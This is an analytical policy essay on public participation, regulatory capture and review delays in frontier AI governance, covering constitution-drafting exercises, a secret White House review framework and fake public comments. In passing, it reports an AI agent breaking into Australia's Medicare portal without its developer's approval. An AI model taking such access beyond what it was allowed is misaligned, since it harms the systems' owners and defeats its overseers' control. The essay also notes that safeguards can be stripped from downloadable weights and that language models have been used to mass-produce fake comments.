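In the experiment, about 1,000 American adults wrote and voted on principles through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. The sample matched the population on age, sex, income and region, but the organisers also screened participants for some familiarity with AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each.

Polis grouped the participants by how they voted and found two main clusters. The researchers then ranked statements by agreement across both, which prevents the larger cluster from simply outvoting the smaller one. For each cluster, the tool estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), and multiplies the two estimates. In a hypothetical case with clusters of 800 and 200 people, a statement supported by 90% of the first and 80% of the second scores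 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement supported by 98% of the first but only 40% of the second scores 0.39, even though total support is almost the same (88% and 86%).

The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant or unworkable, and rewrote the rest as instructions for comparing answers. For example, a statement that AI shouldn't say racist things would become an instruction to choose the less racist answer. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

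Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a request positively where the other model would refuse. The comparison is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the new principles themselves reduced the bias, because the two constitutions also differed in length and wording.

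These were research models, but the experiment had one effect on a product. In 2024 Anthropic credited it for a new principle on respect for disability rights in the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer document, so it is hard to know how much the public's contribution still affects Claude.

### Asking people to rank answers

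OpenAI's collective alignment exercise of August 2025 started from the company's existing Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in several countries looked at prompts with no single right answer, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and looked for where the two rankings differed.

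The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some of them and publicly explained why it had rejected or postponed others. For instance, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let a model write political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI rejected that change, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting. Governments rarely responded as fully in the consultations above.

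That refusal matters for non-users because the people who receive a targeted political message are not the ones who asked the model to write it. On this question, OpenAI's staff gave them more protection than the participants would have. People who rank replies to a prompt naturally take the position of the person who typed it. To find out what participants think non-users are owed, an organiser would have to show them the non-user's side, for example by telling them what happened to a woman whose photograph was altered before they rank the replies.

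In March 2026, Anthropic published a much larger exercise, in which an AI interviewer asked about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they hoped for and feared from AI. Some spoke as workers who were worried about losing their jobs. But Anthropic invited only users, which excluded someone like a translator who had lost her clients and never used Claude. The interviews were also research, and no release depended on them.

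### Why companies rarely do this

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people who "use or are affected by" systems like ChatGPT should be able to influence their rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) examines how far companies had acted on such statements, using interviews with three outside experts and nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs. The people in the labs believed in public participation, but their companies used it only occasionally and without consistent standards.

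They described four obstacles. Participation takes a lot of time and money, and managers are often rewarded for other things. The staff who run these projects tend to work apart from the teams that build products, so a panel can produce a good report that no engineer plans to use. Commercial secrecy also limits what staff can tell participants. For a frontier model, secrecy may be the worst obstacle, because a panel can't judge a release if the developer won't describe what the model can do.

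The Ada Lovelace Institute found that participation is difficult when a system has no clearly defined use. General-purpose models lack one, which may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI asked participants about broad principles and sample conversations.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles are, and the companies have changed since 2023, but the incentives have probably not improved. The institute noted at the time that Microsoft and Meta had cut teams working on ethics and responsible innovation while developers raced to release products. That race has since sped up.

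### Who is missing from a representative sample

A representative sample of the public will include few of the people a particular release puts at risk. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% reported being victims of sexual deepfakes. At that rate, a survey of 1,000 people would include about 22 victims. A panel of 60 would include one or two on average, with about a 26% chance of including none.

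Displaced workers can be even harder to find. The United States has very roughly 80,000 jobs for translators and interpreters and 260 million adults, so a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a one in four chance of including even one translator or interpreter. A lottery of citizens also can't select a public body whose server an AI agent might break into.

The voting rule in Collective Constitutional AI wouldn't have solved this. It protects a minority large enough to form its own cluster, and 22 people among 1,000 probably wouldn't. Disabled people, whose interests did reach Claude's constitution, are a much larger group. Their case also shows that people will support a principle that mainly benefits others, so victims don't always need to be a majority, or even to take part. But someone has to think of their problem, which is less likely when the harm is new or humiliating to describe.

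An organiser could recruit a larger share of victims and affected workers than the population contains. That would improve the discussion, but the group would no longer have the same make-up as the public, and someone would have to decide which harms justify extra places.

These exercises also fell short of what non-users need, because participants helped shape how a model answers while the companies kept the decision on whether to release it. Shaping a model's behaviour can still protect non-users. For example, a principle that stops a model from undressing people in photographs protects them every time someone asks it to. But this protection lasts only as long as the safeguards do, and people can remove them from a model with downloadable weights. A model may also violate its principles. An agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without OpenAI's approval, and no public vote would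 have approved of it either.

### The case for random selection

Defenders of panels can point out that people missing from a random sample are often missing from open consultations too, and that random selection keeps organised interests from choosing who takes part. A campaign can't volunteer 3,000 supporters, and a company can't send its lobbyists, whereas AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU code of practice. Panel members also have no career in AI policy to protect, so they are freer to annoy a developer or a minister.

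However, random selection weakens all organised groups, including those that speak for non-users. About 2.4 million people work in the UK's creative industries, or roughly 4% of adults. They would have had about 45 places in a random sample of 1,000, and people who like free AI tools might well have outvoted them. But they made up most of the respondents to the open consultation, and the government dropped its plan.

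A panel could hear from a deepfake victim, a translator and a hospital's security staff, then weigh their evidence against the benefits of a release, much as jurors who have never been robbed can judge a robbery after hearing from the victim. But the organiser would still choose the witnesses, the question and the briefing papers. A developer that organises its own panel can exclude lobbyists and still not ask whether to release the model.

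## Who would dominate the process, and can capture be limited?

Capture occurs when the regulated industry or another organised group steers a public decision towards its own interests. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. On that view, a large AI developer might welcome a strict review that it can pass but a smaller rival can't.

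People often use "capture" too loosely, since a developer that gets what it asked for may have been right. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), say that anyone who alleges capture should show that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Little of the evidence on AI meets that standard. Most of it shows who had access to officials, which is easier to document than what the access changed.

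### Numbers and money

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot to lose tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter would cost a developer $10 million a year and save 200,000 people $100 each. The filter is worth having because it prevents $20 million of losses. But the developer could sensibly spend millions to avoid it, while none of the people it would protect has reason to spend more than $100, and each can hope that somebody else will do the work.

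The theory fits fraud victims and translators better than it fits a woman shown in a fake nude. Her loss is large enough to make her fight, but she lacks money and a way to find other victims.

The best evidence on people affected by products they don't use comes from air pollution, because people downwind of an industrial plant breathe its emissions whether or not they buy what it makes. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic emissions from industrial plants. On average, industry filed about 81% of the comments on a rule and public interest groups about 4%. The groups filed no comments on more than half of the rules.

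### Too much to read

A company can also gain control of a decision by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. Wendy Wagner, the first of those three researchers, had called this "information capture" the year before. An agency must answer significant comments, and no rule limits the number or length of comments a company may file. So a company sends hundreds of pages of technical objections, and it might win in court if the agency overlooks any one of them. Officials spend their time on those objections, and a charity with one part-time expert stops following the process.

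This can happen without anyone lying or hiding anything. The company may not even intend it, because a careful lawyer would file every objection anyway.

A frontier developer would have a further advantage because it runs most of the tests on its own model and can leave out a subject such as job losses.

### Contact before the process opens

In the air-pollution study, the imbalance was much greater before the EPA published a proposal. At that stage, public interest groups averaged less than one recorded meeting, call or letter per rule, and industry had more than a hundred times as many. This was partly because the plants held emissions data that the EPA needed. But someone who supplies the data early also gets to explain the problem, and an agency that has spent two years on a proposal is reluctant to start again when the public sees it.

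The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models followed this pattern, except that the public never saw the proposal. On 19 May 2026, two weeks before President Trump signed the order calling for the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and other companies on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). One draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while some in the industry wanted about 14, according to CNN reporting relayed in New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days, which is much closer to the industry's number, although officials may have had their own reasons for shortening the wait.

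OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then gave feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the three reportedly submitted their edits jointly, so the officials didn't hear the competitors disagree.

The White House announced on 3 August that its AI model evaluation framework was complete, and reviewed it with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be true if a few small firms attended but most were not invited. Neither mentions anyone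 representing people outside the industry.

#### Seven pages that nobody else may read

An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and had to sue on 1 September to get a fuller explanation, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

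On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's list. The government is withholding the seven-page framework itself partly as internal deliberation and partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on either ground.

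Another 28 records are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release. The government says it is withholding them because the partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. If so, a hospital that buys nothing from the developer had no obvious way onto the list. The one benefit the American scheme offers outsiders before a release seems to go to existing customers.

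There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A foreign government could learn what American officials know from a published hacking threshold, and attackers could use a list of partners to decide whom to target for early access. The critics mostly accept that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed on 9 September, allows for withholding some portions but asks for the standards, requirements and structure of the review. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

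The letter's argument about capture mainly concerns smaller developers, and the letter doesn't propose a role in reviews for affected non-users. But one signatory, the National Association of Voice Actors, represents people whose voices a model can copy and whose work it can replace. Its members can't tell whether the review covers either harm, because they can't read the criteria.

### A regulator that the labs would run

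Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report from The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

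The labs' authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The labs first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation only works because of the SEC, and that the labs' authority would have no equivalent agency behind it.

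Non-users would also lose legal rights to comment on draft rules and request records. FINRA has to send most changes to its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for public comment before deciding whether to approve them. A private authority without such a supervisor wouldn't have to publish drafts, take comments or answer them, and the Freedom of Information Act wouldn't apply to it.

The leadership of the AI safety organisation planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is undecided. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, names some of the people under discussion. Candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing nonprofit METR, and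 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, are possible science advisers. The working group hadn't approached everyone on the list. Several of these people know a great deal about dangerous models, and some have been willing to criticise developers, but none represents abuse victims or workers.

Adding outsiders to the board would help only up to a point. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. They think the source of funding matters at least as much as who sits on the board. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only outside money to define "safe" and "tested". They would also reserve seats for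 public interest groups and protect funding for assessments of issues such as privacy.

That last proposal addresses the exclusion that matters most to non-users. Google's plan would create a new regulator for frontier risks to national security and public safety, and leave other harms mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* calls this a power to shape regulation by classification. People harmed by a sexualised image or a lost translation contract would gain little from a seat on the board if those harms were classified as outside the regulator's remit.

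The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that closer government supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Twenty groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, accept those drawbacks. In a letter to senators on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they ask that government and "not AI companies" set binding standards.

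According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress now has three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a revised FRONTIER Act, doesn't meet the groups' demand because it contains no binding federal safety standards. That bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations to verify that a model is safe. Those organisations could be captured too if developers choose and pay them. Nguyen and colleagues compare that arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated.

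### Europe's code of practice

The EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI much more openly, but still faced an accusation of capture. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that developers had their own workshops with the independent experts who wrote the code. Civil society groups had much less direct contact with the experts.

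Nearly 1,000 participants, including academics and campaigners, could comment on successive drafts of the code. The European Commission held that the code is addressed to developers, so the drafters needed to know whether developers could follow it. That is a fair reason for holding some separate meetings with developers, but it doesn't justify leaving out similar meetings with the people the code is supposed to protect.

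It is hard to tell how much the workshops changed the final text. Campaigners found it weaker than they wanted, but Meta refused to sign it, which would be odd if developers had written it themselves. Meta's interests differ from OpenAI's, though, so a text that Meta rejected could still suit OpenAI.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) is the most systematic study of how AI companies might capture policy, though it predates all of these events. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned information management. These were experts' impressions from a small sample, and the study didn't test whether capture had occurred. But a framework whose reviews cover only hacking fits the description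 of agenda-setting well.

### Advocates, rivals and invented people

Other groups can also capture a process. A charity may speak for victims who never asked it to and who disagree with each other. One victim of image abuse may want a ban on every tool that makes sexual images, while another wants only fast removal and as little publicity as possible. The charity's staff have to choose between these positions while also keeping donors happy.

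Donors can affect which harms get attention. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by a co-founder of Facebook, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics thought this steered Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from harms such as discrimination. Supporters replied that Congress badly needed people who understood the technology. Both could be right, and the funding could have steered Congress even if the foundation and the fellows acted in good faith.

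A company can use victims' objections to hide its own commercial interest in blocking a rival's model. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", because when American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supplied the moral argument and bootleggers gained customers. A developer that sells access to its models would gain if regulators blocked a competitor's free, downloadable one, and it could quietly pay for a survivors' group to object. The objection might still be correct, so an agency would have to judge it on the evidence, but it should at least know who paid for it.

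Some participants don't exist. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake:

| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by broadband companies | 8.5 million | For repeal |
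| One 19-year-old student, using invented names | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, often by offering prizes or gift cards. Most of the firms instead attached the names and addresses of real people to comments without their consent. The investigation didn't find that the broadband companies knew about this. The FCC repealed the rules and said it hadn't relied on comments without substance, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. But they made it very easy to dismiss the real comments too.

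Those fakes were fairly crude, and many used identical text, which a computer can find. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all comments submitted. People he surveyed did no better than guessing at telling them from human ones. He told officials and withdrew the comments.

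In 2025 the air-quality board for much of Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits on gas-powered heaters, and rejected the limits. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had generated the campaign with CiviClick, a platform that advertises its AI tools. When the board's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, at least three said they had not written. Too few people replied to show what share of the emails was fake, and the board had other reasons to hesitate, including the cost to homeowners.

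Using AI to write a comment isn't fraud in itself. A translator might use it to turn her figures into an objection the agency has to answer, and a victim who finds it painful to write about what happened might use it for a first draft. The bigger danger is that AI can now produce technical objections that used to require a law firm. A campaign could file 5,000 different ones to a proposed test, each plausible enough that officials have to check it. That would combine fake participation with the overload that Wagner described.

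### Checking who is speaking

American agencies generally don't verify who has commented, and many accept anonymous comments. Requiring commenters to confirm an email address would have caught many of the names the marketing firms used without consent. It would be less effective against someone who can create thousands of email accounts, but a government identity check would stop most of those fake commenters.

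An identity check would also exclude some of the people the process is meant for. A woman whose former partner is stalking her may not want her name in a public file. A foreign official whose server an AI agent broke into has no American identity document. An agency could let a support organisation confirm privately that a commenter is real, though it would then have to trust the organisation.

The easier protection is for agencies to keep judging arguments instead of counting comments. The commenter's identity still matters when a comment reports an experience, such as an abuser's series of small edits, because the agency needs to know that it happened.

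### Paying for the other side

Since the 1980s, California has let groups that represent utility customers claim their lawyers' and experts' fees for taking part in regulation. A group qualifies if it made a "substantial contribution" to a decision of the state's Public Utilities Commission and would otherwise have faced significant financial hardship. The utilities pay the claims and recover the money through customers' bills. A single award can be a few thousand dollars or well over half a million, and the total is usually several million a year. Even $10 million a year would cost each of the state's roughly 13 million households only about 75 cents.

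The money has sustained groups such as The Utility Reform Network, which can afford to contest a rate increase in detail. But it comes afterwards, often long afterwards, so a group needs savings or a lawyer willing to wait for payment. The commission also decides whether its own critics contributed anything, so they may not be paid at all. A survivors' organisation with three employees couldn't take that risk on a model release, and would need at least part of the money in advance.

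Federal attempts have been less durable. A 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission pay people to take part in its rulemakings, up to $1 million a year in total. Businesses complained that the commission was funding groups that agreed with it, and Congress restricted the programme and later repealed it. In 1978 Congress authorised an office at the federal energy regulator that would help the public participate and could pay intervenors' costs, but the regulator didn't open it until 2021.

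Most states also have a proxy advocate for utility customers, a public office whose staff represent them in rate cases. Customers don't have to organise, prove hardship or even know about a case to be represented. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found in a 2009 paper that settlements Florida's office negotiated with utilities accounted for about three-quarters of the total reduction in rates between 1976 and 2002. Customers might have got some of those reductions without the office, so this is an upper limit on what it achieved.

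An equivalent office for affected non-users would have a harder job. Nearly all utility customers want lower bills, but a translator may want a release delayed while a hospital patient may want it sooner. The office would need to say openly whom it represented in each review, or have separate staff for groups that disagree. Its budget would also depend on a legislature that developers can lobby.

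### A seat beside the regulator

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

Giving a group access to the official's file and the right to sue should reduce capture even if the group rarely wins an argument. An official can't quietly let a company off while someone else is reading the same file and can sue. If a developer has a 30% chance of winning over the official and a 20% chance of winning over the group, and the two are independent, its chance of winning over both is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. In practice they aren't fully independent, because the same money and arguments work on both, so the true figure would be between 6% and 20%.

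Yackee and Yackee's earlier results on rulemaking fit this, since business influence grew as businesses made up more of the commenters. Workplace safety offers more direct evidence. American law lets a workers' representative accompany a government inspector on site visits, and unions are much better placed to use that right than unorganised workers. In *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), David Weil found that unionised workplaces were more likely to be inspected, received closer inspections, and paid larger penalties for violations.

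A group sitting in on the review of a frontier model would see unreleased test results, including some that would help an attacker, so it would need security vetting and could tell the people it represents very little about what it learned. Those people would then struggle to notice if the group grew too friendly with the developer. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed guarding against such capture by letting other groups compete for the seat. Union members can also vote out a representative who goes easy on an employer. But women with photographs online have no membership list and no election, so a government agency would probably have to choose between the competing groups for them.

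## How much delay would participation cause?

Frontier developers release models so often that a slow review could end after the model it examines has been replaced. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, as the Center for American Progress recounts, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months later. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, though it later shelved Astra. These two gaps give a rough scale for judging the length of procedures that non-users might take part in, though they are too few for a reliable average.

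| Event or procedure | Duration |
|---|---|
| Hold on the wide release of GPT-5.6 (26 June to 8 July 2026) | 12 days |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June to 1 July 2026) | 19 days |
| Government access under the June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, from announcing Mythos to releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI, from the planned date of GPT-5.6 to that of GPT-6.1 Astra | 3 to 4 months |
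| Fastest track for a contested nuclear hearing | 147 to 162 days |
| One federal rule, not counting drafting | 210 to 240 days |
| Environmental impact statement (median for those finished in 2024) | 2.2 years |

The figure for a rule adds up the steps that Mark and Scher list. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take up to 90 more days to review the final text. At Anthropic's pace, three or four models could come out over the whole process. The comment period is only a seventh to a quarter of the total, though for a complex rule it can last 180 days, half of a 360-day process. White House reviews typically take about two and a half months, less than the maximum, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*.

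Mark and Scher calculate that getting White House approval for the forms an agency would use to collect information from developers would take 208 days. Their total leaves out the 60-day White House review at the end, which brings the steps they list to 268 days. An agency that sought this approval separately from making the rule could spend longer on the forms than on the rule.

Slow rulemaking doesn't have to delay releases. Unless Congress banned releases until the agency finished writing new criteria, developers could keep releasing models under the old ones, but the old criteria might miss something.

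An impact statement would delay the release. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019. About 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less. Agencies use shorter forms for roughly 99% of their environmental reviews, but a frontier model with significant effects would be unlikely to qualify for those. The typical 45-day comment period on a draft takes up less than 6% of the median time.

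Since June 2023 the law has given agencies two years to finish a full statement and one year to finish a shorter assessment, though they can extend both deadlines. In a letter to Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) counted 153 late assessments and two late statements in the first two years. The low count of late statements doesn't show that the two-year deadline works, because hardly any statement begun under it could have been late yet.

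Lawsuits can add years. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied environmental cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the case. Most reviews never reach an appeals court, and an approval may stay in force while the judges decide. But if a court suspended a model's approval for even a tenth of that time, the delay would be five months.

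The American access window is short compared with these figures. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, called the voluntary framework a "workable starting point" but noted that some might object to the 30-day window. Neither of the summer's two holds included public participation. If the government had opened a 30-day comment period only after clearing GPT-5.6, the total wait would have been 42 days instead of 12.

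### Has procedure made rulemaking seize up?

Participation could cause a longer delay than the number of days set aside for comment, because agencies also spend time preparing for comments and answering them. Many administrative lawyers believe that American rulemaking has "ossified", an argument the law professor Thomas McGarity set out in 1992. They think courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies finish important rules years late or avoid writing them.

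Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990, comparing the time from proposal to final rule before and after the supposed change. The department finished about 80% of the earlier rules within 200 days, but only about 40% of the later ones. Still, it finished 65% of the later rules within a year and about 90% within two. Only 17 rules in the whole period, less than 1%, took five years or more.

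The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed about 88% of its proposals, almost the same share as before. It may have avoided proposing some rules, but the study couldn't detect that.

Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. In a 1959 rule on two national parks, the department stated that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were or whether there were any. Its 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, included nearly 6,000 words on the comments received. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. Answering comments probably slowed the department down, but people who commented in 1959 couldn't tell whether anyone had read their comments.

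Pierce's first of two objections, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), is that Yackee and Yackee started timing rules too late. In the study of 90 EPA rules on toxic emissions, the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half afterwards. Pierce applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules took six to eight years. That is a big assumption, because a standard for toxic emissions needs much more preparation than a rule about signs in a park.

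Pierce's second objection is stronger. He accepts that agencies can write minor rules quickly, and argues that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with very high stakes, so an average over all of one department's rules would hide the problem. Criteria for releasing frontier models would certainly be among the high-stakes rules. The Interior data partly fit his point. The Fish and Wildlife Service completed virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which were often controversial and scientifically difficult.

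Even if Pierce is right, public comment isn't clearly the cause of the delay. Public interest groups had hardly any contact with the EPA in the four years before it proposed a toxic-emissions rule. Pierce mainly blames the courts, which can reject a rule if the proposal didn't foreshadow the final version or disclose the data behind it. An agency therefore tries to finish most of its work before asking for comment. Participation could still add delay indirectly, because the agency is preparing for people who will comment and then sue. This is the best reason to think that a 30-day comment period adds more than 30 days, but nobody has measured how much more.

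Broader studies mostly go against the ossification thesis, which holds that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although the effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* also concludes that ossification is hardly a government-wide problem, though Cato generally favors less regulation.

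Simple comparisons can also mislead. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), rules took over four years on average when the agency published an extra early notice to gather public views. But the notice may not have caused the delay, because agencies tend to use one when a rule is already complicated or contentious. If an AI regulator consulted most widely on its hardest decisions, those decisions would also take longer, and critics could easily blame the consultation.

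### What holds up environmental reviews

Agencies have to tell Congress why they missed an environmental review deadline, and their explanations can be used to roughly separate delays caused by public comment from other delays. In the Council on Environmental Quality's list, the recurring reasons are slow applicants, heavy workloads, and consultations or certificates that other laws require. One air force base, for example, had lost half its natural resources staff. One road project was late partly because officials were still compiling more than 3,000 public comments, and another was on hold because of a lawsuit. These are the agencies' own accounts, and officials would probably rather blame an applicant than their own backlog, but they could also have blamed public comment if they resented it.

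*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, cites earlier research that found financing, staffing and coordination between agencies to be important and overlooked causes of delay. Its own data on energy projects don't test whether reviews caused the delays. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reviewed other studies and concluded that environmental reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late. Both groups would like this to be true, but official figures give them some support. The median wait between a finished statement and the decision was 2.8 months, far longer than the 30 days usually required.

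Recent environmental reviews in the United States also show how quickly an agency can finish when it wants to. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that the Interior Department plans to complete full environmental impact statements within a month and signed off on one shorter environmental assessment after 14 days. That schedule leaves outsiders little time to read a draft.

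Agencies that work quickly may fare worse in court later. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies which spent longer on their environmental documents won more often in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. That comparison is weak, because logging in national forests may attract lawsuits however carefully the service writes its documents. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* reports a similar trade-off for rules with large economic effects. Agencies that involved a wider range of staff finished these rules sooner, but courts seemed more likely to overturn rules finished faster.

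No study cited here isolates the effect of public comment. The evidence suggests that public comment accounts for a small part of most delays, and that funding more staff would often save more time than shortening the comment period. An AI agency with 20 technical experts could be slow even without public comment.

### What waiting costs

A delay deprives the public only of what the new model can do and existing ones can't. A hospital that could find the holes in its software with an available model loses little by waiting a month for a better one, but if only the new model can find them, an attacker may get in before the hospital can fix them.

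If a developer works on its next model while the current one waits for review, a fixed wait before each release doesn't accumulate. With a 30-day wait, every model would reach customers 30 days later than it otherwise would, including the tenth. The delay would grow if the developer needed revenue or feedback from one release to make the next, or if reviews took longer than the gap between releases and the reviewing agency could handle only one at a time.

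If all American developers face the same delay, none of them gains much on the others, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gain on them all. If the American lead were six months, a 30-day wait would use up about a sixth of it, and a 240-day wait all of it. This is partly a safety problem, because customers who switched to a foreign model with downloadable weights could remove its safeguards, which might leave non-users worse off than if the American model had come out on time. The risk is small for a wait of a few weeks but serious for one of eight months.

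A developer can also keep using a model internally during the delay, so its own researchers get the benefits and outsiders such as Amazon's security team have no chance to find the flaws. A longer wait could give unreleased agents, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, more time to operate without the safeguards of a public product. If the review applied only to "new" models, developers would have a reason to describe a large improvement as an update.

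### What waiting can save

A delay prevents harm only if someone uses it to make the release safer. Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A month-long comment period would have prevented much of that harm, with very little loss to other users, if it had persuaded xAI to block requests to undress real people. If xAI had changed nothing in response, the same images would have appeared a month later.

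Hacking is different because a delay can help even when the model stays the same. The owners of vulnerable software can use the time to fix it, if someone tells them about the flaws or gives them early access to the model.

The value of a delay also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month's delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits and that a flaw in the model would do $50 million of harm a week.

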